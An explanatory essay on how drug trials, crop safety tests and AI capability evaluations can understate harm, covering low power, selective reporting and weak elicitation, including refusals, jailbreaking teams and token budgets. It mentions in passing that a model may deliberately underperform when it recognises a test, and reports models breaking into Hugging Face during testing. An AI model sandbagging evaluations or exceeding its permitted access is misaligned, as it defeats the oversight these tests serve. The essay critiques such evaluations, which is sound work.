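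Tyl's later mouse study included the hormone estradiol as a positive control, but *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects that only a high dose of it had an effect. The experiment therefore showed that it could detect a strong estrogenic effect, but the dispute was about weak ones. This objection seems right in principle, because a positive control is informative only if its effect is about as small as the effect the test is supposed to rule out. The article also objects that the untreated mice had prostates more than 70% heavier than those in comparable studies, while *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* considers the weights normal for the animals' age and housing.

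Critics claim that regulators have also made choices that favor null results. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dismissed seven of the eight animal studies it reviewed, all of which reported adverse effects at low doses. Its reasons included testing fewer than three doses or using fewer than ten animals per group. These standards are sensible for small academic experiments, but they mostly exclude positive findings. The US government then ran a joint program with academics, called CLARITY-BPA, to resolve the disagreement. *Exposed*, an investigation by the environmental news site EHN, reports signs of bisphenol A contamination in a preliminary CLARITY study and says the FDA insisted on using an estrogen-insensitive rat. If that is correct, an agency with no product to sell designed a test with the same two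 weaknesses.

### Short follow-up

A study can also end before a harm becomes visible. The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was on sale from 1999 to 2004. The placebo-controlled APPROVe trial found 1.5 thrombotic events, such as heart attacks and strokes, per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo (p = 0.008). *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that the difference became significant only 18 months after patients started the drug.

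This does not show that Vioxx was safe for the first 18 months. Suppose a trial follows 1,000 patients in each group for three months and the APPROVe rates apply from the first day. On average, there would be about four events on Vioxx and two on placebo, which gives p = 0.69. After three years there would be about 45 and 23, with p close to 0.01. Although the risk is the same throughout, a company that stops at three months can truthfully report no significant difference.

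A trial report can also leave out later results when the early ones look better. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes the case of the painkiller celecoxib. The published trial report gave six-month results, although twelve-month data showed no advantage over the older drugs.

The number of people affected can be very large. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the APPROVe trial's rate of 16 excess heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to more than 80 million users, suggesting 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, since many people take a painkiller for much less time than the patients in the three-year trial.

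### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck's VIGOR trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx (rofecoxib) or naproxen, an older painkiller, chiefly to compare damage to the stomach and gut. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier 2000) reported 2.1 confirmed gastrointestinal events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. The abstract described the heart attack rate as "lower" on naproxen, at 0.1% against 0.4% on Vioxx, which presents a fourfold difference as a benefit of the older drug. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

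The article reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that a Merck memo from July 2000, disclosed in a lawsuit, indicated that at least two of the authors had known about all 20 more than four months before publication. Merck answered that the other three had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The trial had different cut-off dates for heart events and stomach events. If a trial stops counting heart attacks while it is still counting stomach bleeds, the drug's benefit has more time to show up than its harm.

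Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR co-author, told Pharm Exec that an independent safety board decided during the trial that it needed to look at heart events and set a specific cut-off date for them. Having an independent board choose the date is some protection against a self-serving choice by Merck. But a date that a board picks mid-trial, after deciding that heart events need attention, isn't "pre-specified" in the way a date in the original plan would be.

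A timeline in CMAJ shows that Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000, three months before the article appeared, and that the FDA posted a review with all 20 the following February. Readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, were less well informed. Its editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen wrote that they learned of the extra heart attacks in 2001 but believed until November 2005 that the authors had not known of them in time to include them. Physicians who asked Merck for more information in the summer of 2001 received a reprint of the article and a four-page letter. According to the law firm Beasley Allen, the higher rate of 0.5% was on the last page.

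The omission did not turn a significant result into a null one. The published relative risk of 4.25 implies four heart attacks on naproxen. The two groups were about equal in size, so if the drugs carried the same risk, each heart attack would be equally likely to occur in either group. An exact test gives p = 0.007 for 17 against four and p = 0.0015 for 20 against four. At least eight of the 20 would have to be left out for the result to lose significance, since 12 against four gives p = 0.077.

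The three events mattered more for the narrower claim that only people already at high risk were in danger. Curfman told HealthDay that they changed both the level of risk and this claim. The claim is a null result for everyone else, and it rests on fewer heart attacks, so three more can make a large difference. Merck maintained that the additional events did not materially change any of the article's conclusions. Curfman also said that a Merck editor had deleted data on heart attacks and deaths from a draft two days before submission.

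*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* is critical of Merck, and a letter responding to it complains that the article's authors were working for plaintiffs' lawyers. The letter also defends the chair of the safety board against the article's suggestion of a conflict of interest, and points out that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA hearing in February 2001. The lawyers' payments are a good reason to check the critics' claims, but accepting the dates and the count of 20 does not require trusting the critics.

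### Disputed deaths in the ADVANTAGE trial

In ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial of Vioxx, the dispute was over which deaths to count as cardiac. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published article omitted some of the patients who died, including a woman whose death had been debated inside Merck. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the initial paper before asking him to help. He said of the woman's death, "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

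When events are rare, how investigators classify a few deaths can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. In a hypothetical trial, one group takes a new painkiller and an equally large group takes an old one. Six patients on the new drug and one on the old drug have heart attacks, so an exact test gives p = 0.13. Two more patients on the new drug die suddenly at home, and nobody performs an autopsy. If the investigators record both deaths as "cause unknown", the difference stays nonsignificant. If they count one as a heart attack, p falls to 0.07, and if they count both, it falls to 0.039.

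A sudden death at home is often cardiac but may not be, so either classification could be defensible. The person who decides may be biased if they know which drug the patient took and what the total would become. The usual safeguard is to have a committee classify every death under written rules, without knowing the treatment. This stops the company from doubting only the deaths that count against its drug, though the committee can still classify deaths incorrectly.

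### Which harms appear in the report

A published report can omit a harm that the trial recorded properly. McGauran and colleagues found reporting bias in research on 40 medical conditions, covering about 50 drugs, operations, diagnostic tests and preventive treatments, so the problem extends beyond a few notorious drugs.

Whether sponsors make this bias worse is harder to establish for harms than one might expect. *Room for improvement?*, a survey of systematic reviews of adverse effects, could not reliably compare the conclusions of manufacturer-sponsored and independent reviews because too few reviews stated who had paid for them. Many of the reviews also looked only for adverse effects chosen in advance. This limits selective reporting, but it also gives authors a respectable reason to ignore a harm that nobody expected.

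*Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 2* examined 70 reviews of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain. Twenty-six reported only the harms they had specified in advance, and 31 did not report whether they had used a rule to select harms. Thirteen used a rule, in some cases a numerical one such as reporting only harms that occurred in at least 2% of participants. A threshold like that saves space and treats every drug alike, but it excludes rare harms, however serious. About 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had heart attacks, so a report that followed the 2% rule would have left out all 20 cases.

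## Small samples and rare harms

A developer can report every result honestly and still miss a harm. If it tests too few people or prompts, a real danger will often produce a nonsignificant result or no harmful events at all. Anyone can calculate before the test begins how large a danger it is likely to miss.

### The smallest effect a test can detect

Suppose a developer tests a model's uplift by grading each volunteer's plan from 0 to 100, with n people in each of two groups. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

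A one-sided test at the 5% level looks only for improvement, and the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would be significant only half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

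(1.645 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) ≈ 2.49 × σ√(2/n).

With 25 people in each group, the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect is about 0.70 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the model would have to raise the average score by about 14 points, enough for the average volunteer with the model to outscore 76% of the people without it. The test would miss an improvement of 10 points nearly half the time.

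A group of 25 can be large enough. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) works through a trial of a treatment that should lower blood pressure by 15 mm Hg, where past experiments suggest a standard deviation of 20. The formula gives about 22 patients per group, because the expected effect is large (0.75 standard deviations). The same group size is a poor choice if a much smaller effect would matter. A developer also needs a realistic estimate of the standard deviation, which careless grading increases. Noisy scores make a null result more likely even if the graders favor neither group.

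For plans that pass or fail, the standard error depends on the two pass rates. If the rate is p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the minimum detectable effect is the difference d = p₂ − p₁ that satisfies

d = 2.49 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

Since p₂ appears on both sides, the usual method is to try values until the equation balances. The table gives the results for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. They are approximate, especially for small groups.

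| People per group | Smallest detectable rise in average score | Smallest detectable rise from a 10% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 standard deviations | to 38% |
| 50 | 0.50 standard deviations | to 29% |
| 100 | 0.35 standard deviations | to 23% |
| 400 | 0.18 standard deviations | to 16% |

Detecting a difference in scores half as large takes four times as many people. Correcting for several tests raises the 1.645 cut-off, so the study needs even more people.

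### Safety tests of genetically modified crops

Companies that sell insect-resistant crops have faced this problem with US regulators. Their plants produce Bt toxin, a bacterial protein that kills certain pests. The companies had to test whether it also harmed other species, such as honeybees and earthworms. *Improving Risk Assessment for Nontarget Safety of Transgenic Crops* (Marvier, 2002) examined 29 of these experiments from three companies. Most had between two and six replicates per treatment, and each replicate was usually a batch of animals.

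Marvier could get enough information to calculate the required sample size for only five studies. One of them had a 90% chance of detecting a 50% drop in survival, growth or reproduction. None had a 90% chance of detecting a 20% drop, which would have taken between 16 and 39 replicates. In the studies she reviewed, the companies always interpreted a nonsignificant result as evidence of safety, without considering statistical power.

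Few of the experiments used more replicates than the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) recommended minimum. This did not surprise Marvier, because the companies had invested heavily in the crops and would probably prefer a null result. But the companies were also following the agency's guidance, and a fixed minimum lets a company comply fully with a test that is unlikely to detect an effect. A scientific panel advising the EPA recommended first choosing the effect to detect and the desired power, then calculating the number of replicates.

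The experiments did use high doses, usually exposing animals to 10 to 100 times the concentration that kills half of the target pests, which makes a toxic effect more likely to appear. Marvier accepts that this is conservative, but she is less satisfied with the duration, since the earthworm tests typically lasted 14 days and earthworms can live for about a year in nature. Even with a high dose, a small experiment can miss an effect. She gives the example of a weevil that cut seed production in a native thistle by 86%. The original study compared 181 infested flower heads with 40 uninfested ones, but with five in each group the difference would not have been significant.

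### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology also had too little statistical power. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, without using a dangerous pathogen. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

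The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with the models, a difference that a study with about 75 people per group has a 90% chance of detecting. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study also greatly overestimated the success rates, predicting 12% with the internet alone and 27% with the models.

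With the actual group sizes and a starting success rate of 6.6%, the trial had 80% power only if the models raised that rate to about 22%, more than triple. (A z-test, which relies on a normal approximation, gives a threshold of 20%, but Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious.) Since the internet group had five successes, the group with access to the models would have needed 13 for a significant result.

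Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They calculated afterwards that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Both figures look too high for the exact test, which has roughly 25% and 60% power.

The secondary outcomes were more favorable to the models. Participants with the models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant among all participants. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That comparison is somewhat weaker evidence, because the models could have influenced who kept attending. People with the models also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner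 on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the tasks.

The p-value of 0.059 depended on a change to the analysis. The original preregistration specified a z-test, but Hong and colleagues switched to Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. That was a good reason for the primary outcome, but 95 of the 153 participants succeeded at cell culture, which is enough for a z-test. On the same counts, the z-test gives p = 0.04, so this secondary outcome would have been significant under the original plan, at least before any correction for testing several tasks. Hong and colleagues finalised the change before they knew which participants had used the models, so it was not reverse p-hacking. They also lowered the pass mark for one core task before they knew this.

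To get more information from the few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the Bayesian model and its starting assumptions are right. They estimated the probability of any improvement at 85.5%.

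The abstract links the models to a modest benefit but concludes that they "did not substantially increase" how often novices finished the work. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes a doubling of the success rate, which many people would call substantial. But the abstract also reports the interval and the less favorable secondary results, so readers can see the uncertainty. A system card that quoted only 5.2% against 6.6% would be much more misleading.

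Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication after considering the ethical risks. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Staff at several AI companies helped with its design and operations. Giving an industry body a seat on a board that approves publication could lead to selective reporting, although there is a security reason to review such work before release. Random assignment, blinded assessment and public analysis code all make it harder to produce a null result deliberately. The low power has an innocent explanation, since the tasks were harder than expected.

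### Power calculated after the result

Power calculations can mislead when researchers make them after a null result. A common mistake is to calculate "observed power", which assumes that the true effect equals the one in the sample. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this adds nothing to the p-value. For a one-sided z-test at the 5% level,

observed power = Φ(z − 1.645),

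where z is the observed difference in standard errors and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%, and a p-value of 0.30 always gives 13%.

A nonsignificant result on this test therefore always has observed power below 50%, however many people took part. Even with a million participants, observed power would be 5% if the two groups scored exactly the same. So observed power can't support a developer's claim that a null result is reliable or a critic's claim that a test was too small. The 19% power of the invented test with 40 volunteers is also observed power, because the assumed doubling of the pass rate came from the sample. It adds nothing to p = 0.30 as evidence about the model, but it is still useful for judging the design, since a developer should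 want to detect a doubling whatever the sample shows.

Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. A null result can fail to rule out an effect even when the test would probably have detected an effect of that size. In one of their examples, the average effect in the sample is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result just misses significance. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 4, but 4 lies inside the interval, so the result does not rule it out.

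They describe a related paradox. Suppose two experiments of the same size find the same nonsignificant effect, but the first has less variable data. The first then has more power to detect any given effect, so someone who judges a null result by its power would say it gives the better evidence of no effect. But less variable data also give it the lower p-value, which is stronger evidence that an effect exists.

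After a test, a confidence interval is therefore the better guide. In the novice trial, the 95% interval for the difference in the primary outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with the models to 6.9 points higher. At the upper end, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 13.5%, so the data don't rule out a doubling. They fit poorly with a rise to 22%, even though a trial of that size would detect such a rise only about 80% of the time.

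This criticism doesn't apply to every power calculation made after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against applying it to all of them. Hong and colleagues calculated power for a doubling and a tripling of the odds, not for the effect they had observed, and Marvier used drops of 50% and 20%. Those calculations show how likely the studies were to detect effects of those sizes. They mislead only if someone uses them in place of an interval to judge how large the true effect might be.

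Low power also doesn't make a study worthless. *Current Sample Size Conventions* (Bacchetti, 2010) argues that no general rule can establish that studies with less than 80% power are inadequate, and that a study's most important results are its estimates and confidence intervals. Before the novice trial, there was no comparable public data on how often beginners complete such tasks, with or without AI, so even a wide interval is an improvement, provided the developer reports the whole interval.

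### When no harmful event occurs

Some tests have no comparison group and only count harmful events. In the VIGOR trial, 0.5% of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack. At that rate, a trial of 150 patients would have a 47% chance of recording no heart attacks. The company could then truthfully report that none occurred.

The rule of three shows how much risk such a result leaves open. If each of n independent trials produces a harmful event with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

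p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. If none of 20 novices completes a dangerous task, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

The same rule applies to red teaming, in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to sets of test prompts. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with that rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

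The bound applies only to requests similar to those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble genuine attacks.

The rule of three also requires independent prompts, but many are rewordings of the same request. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.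 Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

Developers rarely publish enough for anyone else to make these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. That rate, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

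### How much a clean result proves

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than setting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. Kaur estimated that eight safety suites had between 14.9% and 59.3% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench had 22.6% power, and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, had 18.7%. For 80% power, each model would need about 3,679 prompts in a one-sided test or 4,670 in a two-sided test. The formula for comparing two proportions gives the same one-sided figure.

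If a new model doubles the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1%, a comparison on AdvBench will miss the increase more than three times in four. The developer can then report that it found no significant increase.

Kaur's study is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, an industry laboratory. She assumes a 1% harm rate for every suite, so the power figures depend only on the number of prompts. XSTest, which has the lowest power, checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench, which has the highest, consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures a harm rate. Kaur acknowledges both limitations. The figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are more relevant, and the arithmetic behind them is standard.

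She also argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, because a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm is common. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of giving none across the 520 AdvBench prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish between those two rates.

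Kaur also claims that, when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. She calculates that it is 1.4 times as strong at a 1% harm rate. The calculation is correct but easy to misread, because both results favor the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so getting only one suggests that the true rate is lower. Getting none suggests this more strongly, as one would expect.

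The difficulty is greatest for rare harms. The table shows Kaur's calculations of the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Below 0.1% |
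| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The number of clean prompts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a given harm rate and half that rate are equally likely, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know how often models give seriously dangerous help with weapons, and says existing estimates are contested. If the rate is low enough, she recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark.

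Measuring a harm rate is also different from testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. One reproducible harmful answer is enough to show that the model can produce it. Evaluators who get thousands of clean answers may just not have found the right prompt, and a determined attacker can choose prompts deliberately and keep trying until one works.

A better test can therefore provide more evidence than additional prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, so one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts in a rare-harm benchmark. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. These rates are illustrative. A developer would have to measure the success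 rate against dangerous models with a positive control, by running the campaign on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

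## Weak elicitation and low capability scores

Adding volunteers or prompts makes an estimate more precise. But if the model performs below its ability during the test, the score will still be too low, and the added precision will make it look more reliable.

Most ways of saving effort on elicitation also lower the score. An evaluator can therefore get a null result more easily through weak elicitation than by adjusting data, because weak elicitation only requires doing less work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes capability tests as lower bounds, since a model may be able to do more than the evaluators elicited.

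### Choices that lower a score

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If they test a version that refuses, it may score low even on questions it could answer. An attacker may get around the refusals, or remove them by retraining a model whose weights are public. Testing an early checkpoint, a version saved before training ends, also tends to lower the score because later training adds ability. But it can raise the score if the developer hasn't yet trained the model to refuse.

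Many tasks require a model to run code or look things up. An agent program passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results, so the model can work in many steps. The score falls if a tool is missing or the program loses track of earlier steps. Evaluators also limit how long a model can work, often by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words) it reads and writes. A run that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was making progress.

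The chance of success can rise sharply with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. Extra attempts matter most when an attacker can tell which one worked. A crashing program is an obvious sign of success, but a novice with twenty laboratory plans may not know which one would work.

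The results of uplift tests also depend on the users, because people who have never learned to question a model or spot its errors get less help from it. They are the right people to test if the concern is about novices, but their results don't show what a trained user could achieve. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

### How refusals dilute an effect

Suppose 20% of volunteers pass a test with the internet alone, and help from a model would raise this to 40%. The true uplift is 20 percentage points. If the model refuses to help a fraction r of the volunteers, who then fall back on the internet, the expected measured uplift is only

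(1 − r) × 20 points.

The table shows the results for 1,000 volunteers in each group, assuming that the observed pass rates match the expected ones.

| Share of volunteers refused | Measured uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 16 to 24 |
| 50% | 10 points | 6 to 14 |
| 75% | 5 points | 1 to 9 |
| 90% | 2 points | −2 to 6 |

If the model refuses 90% of the time, the measured uplift is not significant and the interval looks reassuringly narrow. The interval excludes any uplift above six points, even though the model provides 20 points of uplift when it answers. With 100,000 volunteers per group, the difference would become significant, but the estimate would still be about two points.

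If the developer reports the refusal rate, readers can undo the dilution by dividing the estimate and its interval by 1 − r. In the last row, this gives an uplift of 20 points with an interval from about −16 to +56, which is wider than the interval of −8 to +48 from the invented test with 40 volunteers. A study of 2,000 people can therefore measure a model's ability less precisely than a study of 40 people in which the model always answers.

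This correction is rough because it assumes that refusals are random and take up no time. In practice, models are more likely to refuse dangerous questions, which may be where their help matters most.

The uncorrected figure measures how much the refusing version helps people who don't get around its refusals, which is useful for judging safeguards. But a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability needs to test a version that doesn't refuse.

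### The RAND red-team study

Refusals affected one of the first public uplift studies. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers role-played attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models, LLM A or LLM B. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

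Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). None of the plans counted as satisfactory. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.2 to +0.8, which is wide because the study was small. The study also elicited the model's capabilities weakly.

LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead", and another found the model very hard to jailbreak (trick into answering). Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why LLM A's teams scored about the same as the teams without a model.

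Refusals explain less of LLM B's result. It discussed an attack more readily, but the teams using it scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.25). It gave useful information in small pieces, sometimes after four or five requests, and users had to check its answers.

The report concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' "capability frontier". It also acknowledged that inexperienced teams or limits in the study's design could produce a null result even if the models had the capability. The second statement is better supported, because the score of a team that gives up on a model and uses Google is almost no evidence of the model's capability.

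After seeing the teams struggle, RAND added a team whose members were experienced at jailbreaking. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the study. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this was almost double the average of the corresponding teams. The chat logs suggested that the team had done well mostly by reading the scientific literature carefully, rather than through better elicitation. Only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

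Two other teams had a model but little experience with either AI or biology. Their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of the 15. RAND had no comparable team without a model, so these scores don't show whether the model helped them.

RAND doesn't sell AI models and had no obvious commercial reason to want a null result, but it used models that refused requests. The later trial with 153 novices reduced refusals by switching off the models' safety classifiers.

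### The same security tests with better tools

Two teams that gave the same model the same tests provide a clearer demonstration of weak elicitation. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests developed at Meta. Some of them concerned buffer overflows, in which input exceeds the memory a program has set aside for it and overwrites other data. A model scored 0.5 for overwriting a target value and 1.0 for changing it to a value that met the test's requirement.

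Most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from the full set of exploitation tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence "in their present states". Meta tested its own and competitors' models with their default or recommended settings, so there is little reason to suspect it chose the format to hide its own models' abilities.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, argued that the format was unrealistically hard. A model received the source code and had to reply with the winning input, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Google's agent program, Naptime, gave models a code browser, Python, a debugger and automatic checking of their solutions, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

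The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, with Google's own rerun of Meta's prompt as the baseline.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

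Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt raised it to 0.20, entirely through partial solutions. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the model reason and use tools.

The two weaker models gained much less from Naptime because they had trouble combining several tools. But when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. An evaluator who stopped before adding that sentence could have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

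The gains were smaller on a second group of tests, in which models had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and reached 0.76 with 20 Naptime attempts. But some of the programs had an unintended flaw that was easy to trigger. After Google removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55, and the best model reached 0.58. Part of the improvement also came from a more reliable way of detecting crashes. With that detector and 20 attempts, Meta's prompt alone scored 0.32 on the corrected tests.

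Google described these models' security research as "rather basic" and noted that the tests always contained a flaw to find, whereas real software may have none. Meta's conclusion about practical danger may therefore have been roughly right in early 2024, even though its scores greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the tests.

That conclusion soon became outdated. Later in 2024, Google used Gemini 1.5 Pro in Big Sleep, a successor to Naptime, and found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database (Willison, 2024). The same model had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

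### Larger budgets for newer models

Evaluators now routinely give models tools, and the token budget has become a more important limit. Older models often got stuck early, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released since November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

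AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with no change to the models, increased the most capable models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours.

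A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a person would need, though this varies a good deal. An agent uses millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed budget therefore affects long attacks most, and these are probably among the most worrying.

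A small token budget also hides progress between models. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, and AISI's estimated trend for the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer who tests a new model with the old budget to keep the comparison fair is therefore more likely to report no significant increase in capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

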